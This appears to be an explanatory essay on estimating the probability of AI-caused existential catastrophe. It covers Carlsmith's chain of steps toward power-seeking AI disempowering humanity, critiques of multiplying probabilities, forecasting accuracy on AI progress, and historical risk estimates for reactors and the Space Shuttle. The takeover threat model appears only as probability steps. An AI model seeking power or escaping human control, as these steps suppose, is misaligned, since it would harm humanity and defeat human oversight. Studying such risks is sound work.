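|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
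| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A year later, Carlsmith raised his estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, according to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report. Small changes to several steps can produce a change this large because the steps' probabilities are multiplied together. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps gives 12%, and subtracting ten points from each gives 1.8%. Few people could honestly claim to know any of these probabilities to within ten points.

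Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction through AI, objected to the method as well as the numbers. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he argued that multiplying the probabilities of steps tends to produce low answers whatever the subject. Someone who knows little about six steps will probably put each near 50%. If catastrophe requires all six, its probability is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. But if *safety* requires all six, the probability of catastrophe is 98.4%. The person knows equally little in both cases, so the answer depends on which outcome they chose to describe as a chain of steps.

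Soares's real-world example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance of passing each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

The multiplication in such forecasts is correct as long as each probability really does assume that the earlier steps have happened. The trouble is that people forget to make that assumption, or don't take it far enough. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is the kind of technology that is very hard to control, in which case each of six steps toward catastrophe has a 90% chance. Otherwise, each has a 10% chance. Before anything happens, every step looks like a 50% chance, and multiplying six of them gives 1.6%. The true probability is

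0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

The difference arises because each step is evidence about which world we are in. Once the first step has happened, we are probably in the hard world, so the second has a probability of 82% rather than 50%. The third has a probability of 89%, and the rest are close to 90%. Similarly, if Trump survived the first two stages, he was probably a much better campaigner than Silver had assumed, so his chances at all the later stages should have been higher.

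Carlsmith agreed that hidden common causes could link his steps, but he did not accept that chains are misleading in general. Some claims do require many separate things to happen, he argued, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterward be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. He thought an argument should be split where it naturally divides, with any common cause made a separate step. He also doubted that most routes to an AI catastrophe bypass his steps, since nearly all involve powerful systems that are hard to align and that people have strong reasons to build.

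There is no agreed way to make those divisions, though. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same argument but adds a separate claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. An extra step that the others already imply should get a probability near 100% and leave the overall estimate unchanged, but people rarely write 100%. Soares put his own numbers into two versions of Carlsmith's argument and got 77% with three steps and 69% with six, even though he was warning about this effect at the time.

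An eight-point difference is small next to the gap between 69% and 5%, so the format can't be the main reason that Soares and Carlsmith disagree. They gave very different answers to individual steps. Soares put the probability that alignment is much harder at 90%, while Carlsmith put it at 40%. For the damage growing until humanity loses power, Soares gave 95% and Carlsmith again gave 40%. Putting Soares's two answers into Carlsmith's table raises its result from 5% to 27%. The decomposition is more useful for narrowing the argument from whether AI is dangerous to these two claims than for producing a probability.

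### Averaging over uncertain steps

Carlsmith's calculation uses a single number for each step. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates tried to account for the wide range of numbers people would give. Bates surveyed 42 readers of online communities that take AI risk seriously about each step in a version of Carlsmith's argument that assumed advanced AI would be invented at some point. A computer then picked one person's answer to each step at random, choosing separately for each step, and multiplied the answers together. It did this 5,000 times.

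Just over half of the resulting products were below 3%, while about 5% were above 50%. Low results are common because one low answer keeps the product low even when the others are high. For example, four steps at 60%, one at 10% and one at 100% give about 1.3%. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not under 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

That 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds, which gives a lot of weight to very low values. Other ways of summarizing the same survey give very different results:

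| Treatment of the 42 people's answers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Average each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Mix different people's answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.7% |
| Mix different people's answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Keep each person's answers together, then take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Keep each person's answers together, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |

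Several readers replied that anyone deciding what to do about the risk needs the arithmetic mean. They were right, at least if the 5,000 products stand for worlds we might be living in, as Bates suggests. Expected loss depends on the average probability, and a low-risk world doesn't cancel out a high-risk one. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk is 0.1% and an even chance that it is 50%. The geometric mean of odds is about 3%, and the arithmetic mean is about 25%. If 1,000 planets were in this position, half with each level of risk, we should expect to lose about 250 of them, not the 30 that the geometric mean implies.

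The geometric mean is more defensible for combining several people's opinions about one question, and often does slightly better than the arithmetic mean on ordinary forecasting questions. But if the answers are treated as opinions about one question, the products should not be described as worlds. If half of a group thinks a bridge is safe and half thinks it will collapse, that doesn't make it an even chance that the bridge is safe. The survey measures how much 42 people disagree, and treating their answers as a distribution of possible risks requires the further assumption that each answer is equally likely to be right.

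People who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others, and mixing answers from different people breaks that connection. Very high products become rarer, because they need all six answers to be high. Keeping each person's answers together raises the arithmetic mean from 9.7% to 17.3%. Bates accepted that linked steps were the most serious objection to the method, but thought the effect too small to overturn its main conclusion.

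These criticisms weaken Bates's practical advice less than they weaken the 1.6% figure. If the risk might be either very low or very high, the best policy for an average risk may suit neither case, so it is worth spending resources to find out which is true. Similarly, a homeowner who learns that the house's wiring is either excellent or terrible should call an electrician before buying more insurance.

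### When the calculation may be wrong

The low estimates so far have come from choices about what to put into a calculation, but a low estimate can also be wrong because the calculation contains a mistake. Suppose a scientific report concludes that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that this is the probability of a catastrophe only *if the report's argument is sound*.

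Call the catastrophe X and the statement that the argument is sound A. There are two ways for X to happen. It can happen when the argument is sound, or it can happen when the argument is flawed. These can't both be the case, so their probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

Writing each term as a conditional probability multiplied by the probability of its condition gives

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

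where the vertical line means "given". The report supplies only P(X | A). Ord and colleagues suppose that the chance of a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and that if there is a flaw, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The resulting probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so calculating the report's figure more precisely would barely change the result.

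A flaw rate of one in a thousand is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Most flawed papers are never retracted. A flaw can be in the background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculations. Even simple calculations go wrong surprisingly often. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though a mistake can kill someone. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

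This makes extremely small numbers hard to believe. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing the safety of particle colliders. No one could be confident enough in any argument to justify a probability that small.

An unknown error could make a middling estimate too high as easily as too low, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a lot of room to rise. For the same reason, estimates close to 100% should come down. Suppose someone has an argument that makes an AI catastrophe virtually certain, but accepts a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and would put the risk at 20% if it were. Their overall probability should be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 92%. By contrast, a one in a thousand chance of error hardly changes an estimate of 10%.

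A second argument can greatly lower the estimated risk if it is independent of the first. Suppose two independent arguments each give a risk of one in a billion, and each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk in that case is one in a thousand, the total risk falls to about two in a billion. But arguments on the same subject often share a theory or a data set, in which case the second lowers the estimate much less.

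The formula's weak point is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. If we put it at one in a million in the report example, the total is about two in a billion. If we put it at one in ten, the total is about one in ten thousand, which is 50,000 times higher. Nothing in the report helps us choose between these values, because they apply only if its argument fails. We would have to rely on how often comparable experiments have ended in disaster, which requires deciding which experiments are comparable. The formula therefore gives a good reason to distrust a tiny probability without providing a replacement.

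### Can the frameworks be weighed against each other?

Giving each framework a weight and averaging the answers replaces the disagreement about the probability with a disagreement about the weights. Suppose someone wants the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and considers three answers. Humanity's survival record gives about 0.015% for the 44 years to 2070, Carlsmith's original table gives 5%, and Soares's three-step version gives 77%. With equal weights, the average is 27%. With weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, it is 1.2%. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate either the probability or the weights.

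Weighting the frameworks still leaves a wide range of answers, but it makes the extreme ones harder to defend. Anyone who gives Soares's framework even a 5% chance of being right has to accept an overall probability of at least 3.9%, however low the other estimates are. Someone whose overall probability is below 0.1% has to be almost 99.9% sure that Soares's framework is wrong, and someone who wants to stay above 75% has to be nearly as sure that Carlsmith's is wrong.

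Comparing frameworks is more useful than averaging them, because some are poor guides to the question. The survival record comes almost entirely from a world without advanced AI, so it deserves little weight here, and dropping it removes the lowest of the three answers. Soares suggests also writing a chain of steps for survival, not only for catastrophe. In his illustration, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent, safety-conscious research culture (60%), which multiply to a 22.5% chance. A person who accepted those numbers along with Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe would have 72.5% assigned to neither outcome, and would have to work out which steps were unnecessary or which routes they had missed.

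Someone who has done all this may still have two coherent frameworks, one giving 5% and the other 77%. Weighting them equally gives 41%, a number that neither Carlsmith nor Soares would endorse. Evidence could change the weights if the frameworks implied different probabilities for events before 2070. If an event had an 80% chance of happening by 2028 under the pessimistic framework and a 20% chance under the other, the combined estimate would rise to about 63% if it happened and fall to about 19% if it didn't.

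Events that would help decide between the frameworks are hard to find, and they may not support the one we would expect. Soares thought that AI was unlikely to cause a trillion dollars' worth of damage without going on to kill everyone, because systems would pass quickly from being able to do the first to being able to do the second. Carlsmith expected more gradual progress, with years of experience of dangerous systems along the way. A huge but survivable AI disaster would therefore be some evidence for Carlsmith's picture of how AI develops, even though his framework gives the lower probability of doom.

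## Can anyone's skill at estimating such risks be measured?

When one coherent framework gives 5% and another gives 77%, it would help to know whose forecasts have been right more often. If someone had shown skill at judging catastrophes, their p(doom) would be worth taking seriously even if they couldn't explain it.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody's skill at estimating such risks can be measured, because extinction through AI is too unlike the elections and wars on which forecasters have built their records, and nobody can wait to see whether a forecast about it was right. They also claim that errors about rare events barely affect forecasters' scores, so a forecaster could exaggerate such risks a thousandfold and still score very well. We can check this claim with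 a calculation.

### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always announces it. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one in a million chance. They estimate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each forecaster must make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, before there is a 95% chance that F has the better average score. They conclude that systematic overestimation of such risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

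The answer depends on how large F's advantage is compared with the effect of luck. Call the true probability *p* and G's floor ε, which is 1% here. When *p* is below ε, F's expected advantage under the logarithmic score is

p × ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

For an event with a true probability of 0.1%, F's advantage is 0.0067. But only one event in a hundred has a probability below 1%, and the two forecasters give the same probability for the other 99. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is about ε²/4, or 0.000025. Under the Brier score, F's advantage is (ε − p)² on events with a probability below 1%, and the average over all events is ε³/3, or 0.00000033.

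Luck has a much larger effect. The variance of a single forecast's score is 0.25 under the logarithmic rule and about 0.039 under the Brier rule. In the essay, F and G forecast different events, so luck affects each of them separately. Using a normal approximation (treating the average scores as following a bell curve), each needs to make

N = 1.645² × 2 × variance / advantage²

forecasts, where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a 95% chance. This gives about 2.1 billion forecasts for the logarithmic score and 1.9 trillion for the Brier score.

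The essay's trillion is therefore about right, but its hundred million is about 20 times too low. Its footnote shows only how fast the numbers grow as the floor gets lower, in proportion to 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶, and leaves out the constants. Including them makes the argument look even stronger.

However, there is no reason to give F and G different events. As Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, points out, getting 85% of questions right means nothing unless we know how hard they were, so measuring skill requires matching forecasters against each other. The fairest match uses the same questions. F and G then score identically on 99% of them, whatever happens, and most of the luck cancels out. The variance that matters is now the variance of the *difference* between their scores, about ε²/4 for the logarithmic score and ε⁴/3 for the Brier score:

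N = 1.645² × variance of the difference / advantage²

The result is about 108,000 questions under the logarithmic score and 81,000 under the Brier score. These figures are rough because only about five of the very unlikely events would happen in a set that size, and a normal approximation is crude with so few. Still, 100,000 is about 20,000 times smaller than two billion and more than 20 million times smaller than two trillion.

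An organizer could also replace those 100,000 questions with about 1,000 by keeping only questions on which F and G disagree. Larger errors are easier to catch. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chances are one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be only 5%.

Overestimates of rare events can therefore be detected if there are hundreds of suitable questions. But nobody has such a record for global catastrophes, and a forecaster who had correctly judged 1,000 unlikely bankruptcies and floods might still be wrong about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point in their other objection, that the events are too dissimilar. Their case against relying on track records depends mostly on this objection, and the thought experiment adds less to that case than it seems to.

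They also argue that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters toward high numbers, because the logarithmic penalty is infinite if someone says 0% and the event happens. But if a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, her best answer under either rule is the average, about 0.5%. That is much nearer the higher figure, but it is also the probability she should use to calculate expected losses, so the scoring rule hasn't distorted her estimate.

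### What the tournament's first results showed

Forecasters have no track record on unprecedented catastrophes, so the obvious substitute is their record on nearer-term events. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast both, and by September 2025 its organizers could grade 38 short-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the biggest surprises were in AI.

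| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

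The experts did better on all four. Multiplying the likelihood ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to 1, but that assumes the results were independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

Forecasters made the opposite error on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. For both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The experts may have understood AI better, or specialists may tend to expect fast progress in the technology they study, which would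 have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture.

Individual participants were far more accurate than the educated public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. This is a problem for using such scores to judge catastrophic risk, because a rule that always predicts no change will score very well in every year without a catastrophe but give no warning of the first one.

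In the most direct test, the more accurate participants did not hold different views about 2100. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Such a result could mean that short-range skill is unrelated to long-range judgment, or that 38 questions don't measure skill very well. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in people's scores, any true correlation would appear only half as strong. More questions resolve in 2030, and some may separate experts from superforecasters better. For instance, experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an early book on the dangers of superintelligence, would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

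Skill at short-range forecasting may also transfer badly to long-range questions. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, notes that forecasters improve by predicting, checking and adjusting, which they can't do many times with questions that take decades to resolve. The habits they learn from short-range questions may also mislead them. For example, "things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for a forecast about next month but may be bad advice for one about 2060.

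### Eighteen months of AI progress

Underestimates of AI progress continued after the tournament. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

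| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
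| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers' median in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row refers to problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Todd chose which forecasts to review. As in the tournament, most of the misses share one cause. AI began improving faster in 2024, and early in 2025 forecasters couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. Todd often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He corrected this by the end of 2025 and says his later forecasts were more accurate.

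Forecasters did better in a larger survey by AI Digest. Its 421 respondents, most of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, made forecasts for 2025 at the start of that year. Epoch AI found that their median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and on a test of machine-learning research. It was too high on a software engineering test (88%, against 80.9%) and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. They did worst on revenue, expecting three leading AI companies to reach an annualized $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so the year's results gave little reason to prefer either view.

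Some overconfidence is visible before any outcome is known. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked readers questions about AI in 2027 and had them give ranges they were 90% sure contained the answers. On one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer could fall within more than half of them. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question.

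In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI a forecasting anomaly because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, these forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. Some experts doubt that the pattern needs explaining. Someone who gives a 5% chance to each of 20 unrelated surprises should expect one of them to happen, but if all 20 depend on the same trend, they will tend to happen together or not at all. Several misses in one year can therefore be a single piece of bad luck, but it is harder to explain misses in the same direction year after year this way.

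### Forecasts by AI

AI systems now make forecasts too, and they can answer far more questions than people can. ForecastBench, a continuing comparison run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests them on questions generated automatically from data series such as stock prices and on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI had done before.

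The superforecasters' forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the Institute had to estimate how the same people would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that they had worked mostly alone and done little updating, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. The company has an obvious interest in the matter, but the Institute concedes that its own estimate becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall.

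Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a 0.994 correlation with current market prices when ForecastBench showed it those prices. *The copier line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), calculated that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the price it was shown, after allowing for the number of tests. Superforecasters hadn't either, so this result weakens the case for human skill on those questions as much as the case for AI skill.

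Other evidence also suggests that human and AI forecasters are now close in skill. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat the ten best AI systems by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 the lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from chance. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, drops the view he held a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He still compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches.

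Cheap forecasts make the test of F and G more practical. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast of whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. At that price, 1,000 questions about unlikely events would cost about $8,000, whereas a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars for a single problem. The organizers would still have to wait for the outcomes, because a system tested on past events may already have learned the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, gives this as its reason for doubting most earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters.

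The same review found that forecasters like G already exist. Among the prize-winning systems in Metaculus's fall 2025 tournament, 38% capped their predictions at a minimum and a maximum. The share was 47% among the top 15 and 29% among the lower half of the winners. The likely reason is that one confident mistake can erase a season's gains, while a correct extreme prediction adds little to the score. A cap can be sensible for winning tournaments, but a capped system is useless for telling a 1% risk from a one in a million risk.

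The $8 answer was 7%, a second company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their closeness is reassuring about consistency, but all three could be wrong, and nobody will know until 2040.

Estimates of AI risk also require conditional forecasts, since each step in a chain like Carlsmith's is conditional on the earlier ones. In the Institute's tests around late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. The Institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on as often as they like, counting how often each outcome happens. This can give them something close to the true probabilities that F and G were supposed to know, including those of rare disasters, though skill at predicting a game may not carry over to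 the real world.

### Speed and danger

An estimate of AI's danger combines at least two judgments: how likely powerful AI is to arrive by a certain date, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe if it does. These recent forecasting errors bear mainly on the first, so people who underestimated AI's progress have not necessarily underestimated its danger.

Carlsmith's original calculation began with a 65% chance that building the relevant systems would become possible and affordable by 2070. If we raise that to 100% and change nothing else, the overall risk rises from 5.1% to 7.9%. The correction matters more for earlier dates. Someone who once gave such systems a 1% chance of arriving by 2030, and now gives them 20%, should make their estimate of the risk by that date 20 times higher.

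The conditional probability could rise or fall. Faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control AI, which makes a catastrophe more likely. But someone who expected any AI capable of solving a Millennium problem to be uncontrollable should now worry somewhat less, because one has solved such a problem without disaster. AI's economic effects have also not kept pace with its capabilities. Todd and most other forecasters underestimated the technology but correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by late 2026.

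The strongest reason to connect the two errors is that they might have the same cause. A forecaster who relies on the rule that things usually change slowly will tend to give low probabilities to both rapid progress and catastrophe. If the rule has failed for rapid progress, there is less reason to trust it for catastrophe. But the same rule would have improved the climate forecasts, and predicting no change did well on the tournament's unlikely events. The rule's failure on AI benchmarks is a reason to widen the range of plausible risks, but we can't use it to work out how far to raise the estimate.

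Forecasts about harmful capabilities are somewhat more relevant. In the AI Digest survey that Epoch AI analyzed, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and it did. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. They had underestimated a dangerous capability, but forecasting a catastrophe also requires judging whether anyone would use that help and whether other people would stop them.

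## How have estimates of rare disasters fared in other fields?

Engineers, physicists and security experts have had to estimate the chance of a disaster before the first one happened. Some of those disasters later happened, so we can compare the estimates with the results, which nobody can do for a forecast of human extinction.

### Nuclear reactors

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to promote nuclear power, polled experts on the chance of a major reactor accident, and they put it at around one in a million per reactor per year. The Commission conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure, as the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts.

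Fifteen years later, the Commission paid for an attempt to calculate the probability. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed 60 people for three years at a cost of about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as the regulator, published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often known as WASH-1400. By then American commercial reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without melting any fuel. Laplace's rule of succession would give a risk of about 1 in 200 per reactor-year from that record, but the estimate would be that high mainly because the record was so short.

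Rasmussen's team instead divided the reactor into parts that fail often enough to have records of their own, such as pumps, pipes and valves. They connected the parts with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and works forward, branching at each safety system according to whether it operates. A fault tree starts with the failure of a safety system and works backward to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

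Suppose a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the core then melts if emergency cooling fails. Emergency cooling fails if *both* of its pumps fail or if the valve they share sticks. Each pump fails 1 time in 100, and the valve sticks 1 time in 10,000. The fault tree gives

P(cooling fails) ≈ (0.01 × 0.01) + 0.0001 = 0.0002

and the event tree multiplies this by the chance of a burst pipe, giving 1 in 5 million per reactor-year for this path to a meltdown. Adding up all the paths gives the total risk.

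The calculation assumes that the pumps fail independently. If one pump failure in ten has a cause that also disables the other pump, such as a flood or a repeated maintenance mistake, both will fail about 1 time in 1,000, which makes the risk from this path more than five times higher. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Soares raised the same problem about multiplying the probabilities of the steps toward an AI catastrophe.

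After examining thousands of paths, Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors the US expected to have by 1980. The executive summary put the uncertainty in its probabilities at about a factor of five in either direction. It also stated that those 100 reactors were no more likely to kill 1,000 people than a meteor was.

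The study drew so much criticism that the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not determine whether the study's estimate was too high or too low. Giving operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency had raised the estimate, while handling common-cause failures badly had lowered it, and the study may also have missed some kinds of accident, which would have lowered it further. But the reviewers were certain that the error bands were too narrow. They thought the method was sound wherever there was enough data.

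The NRC disavowed the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall estimate reliable, in a passage quoted by WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power. Some people in the industry thought the study was too pessimistic. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's estimate was most likely 12 times too high and could not be too low by a factor of four or more.

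Accidents since then provide a rough check on the study's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, count three core-melt accidents at commercial reactors worldwide by the end of 2012: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years by then, so the rate was about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the estimate. If the estimate had been correct, the chance of three or more accidents in that time would have been only about 4%.

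It is harder to say whether the accidents also prove that the error bands were too narrow. A factor of five allows for risks as high as 1 in 4,000, so 1 in 5,000 is just inside the range. But three reactors melted at Fukushima, and counting each separately raises the rate to about 1 in 3,000, which is outside the range. The comparison is also imperfect because the study covered only American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design.

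Benjamin and colleagues argue that the estimate was low mainly because the study left things out. Confusing control-room instruments contributed to the Three Mile Island accident, and operators' actions that no risk analysis had covered led to Chernobyl. Excluding those two accidents leaves only Fukushima as a "known" risk and gives a rate of 1 in 15,000, close to the study's figure. This would fit Ord and colleagues' argument that much of the danger lies in the chance that an analysis is flawed. But a rate calculated from one accident is very uncertain, and Fukushima is a doubtful example of a risk the study had analyzed correctly. An earthquake and tsunami caused that accident, and the study had concluded that earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk, a conclusion that Lewis and colleagues found unconvincing in 1978.

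### The Space Shuttle

In the 1960s, a risk analysis for NASA's Apollo program gave less than a 5% chance of success. NASA's administrator stopped such work because he thought the numbers could do "irreparable harm". In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Jones blames that decision for the dangers later built into the Space Shuttle.

Six of the seven Apollo missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded, so the estimate looks far too pessimistic. But Jones also credits the program's success to the engineers' fear of failure, which made them exceptionally careful. A frightening estimate may be right when it is made and look wrong later because people responded to it by reducing the danger.

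NASA made the opposite mistake with the Shuttle. One early study found that solid-fuel rocket boosters like the Shuttle's had failed in about 1 launch in 40. NASA chose to assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. In January 1986, on the Shuttle's 25th flight, a rubber seal in one of the boosters failed and Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, asked people at NASA how likely they had thought it was. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose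 only one.

The engineers also disagreed among themselves. For the main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, while engineers at NASA's Marshall center estimated 1 in 300. Feynman preferred to start from the record of solid-fuel rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. He thought a mature design might reduce this to 1 in 50, and great care might bring it slightly below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable.

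NASA had also misread its own near misses. Officials counted earlier flights as evidence of safety because the crews came home, even though damage to the booster seals was a sign of danger. Hot gas had eroded the seals by as much as a third of their radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the design did not allow for any erosion, so any erosion meant that something was wrong.

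The table compares the two pre-accident views with formal estimates that Benjamin and colleagues collected.

| Source of estimate | Basis | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management, before Challenger | Judgment | 1 in 100,000 |
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982 | Engineering judgment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SERA Inc., 1983 | Mostly failure data | 1 in 35 |
| Working engineers, before Challenger | Judgment | About 1 in 100 |
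| NASA, 1995 | Partial risk model | 1 in 131 |
| NASA, 1998 | Partial risk model | 1 in 234 |
| NASA, 2003–2010 | Full risk model | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, as engineers estimated, the chance of losing at least two would have been 39%. At management's estimate of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. The record therefore supports the engineers' estimate over management's, because losing at least two Shuttles was about 400,000 times as likely under it.

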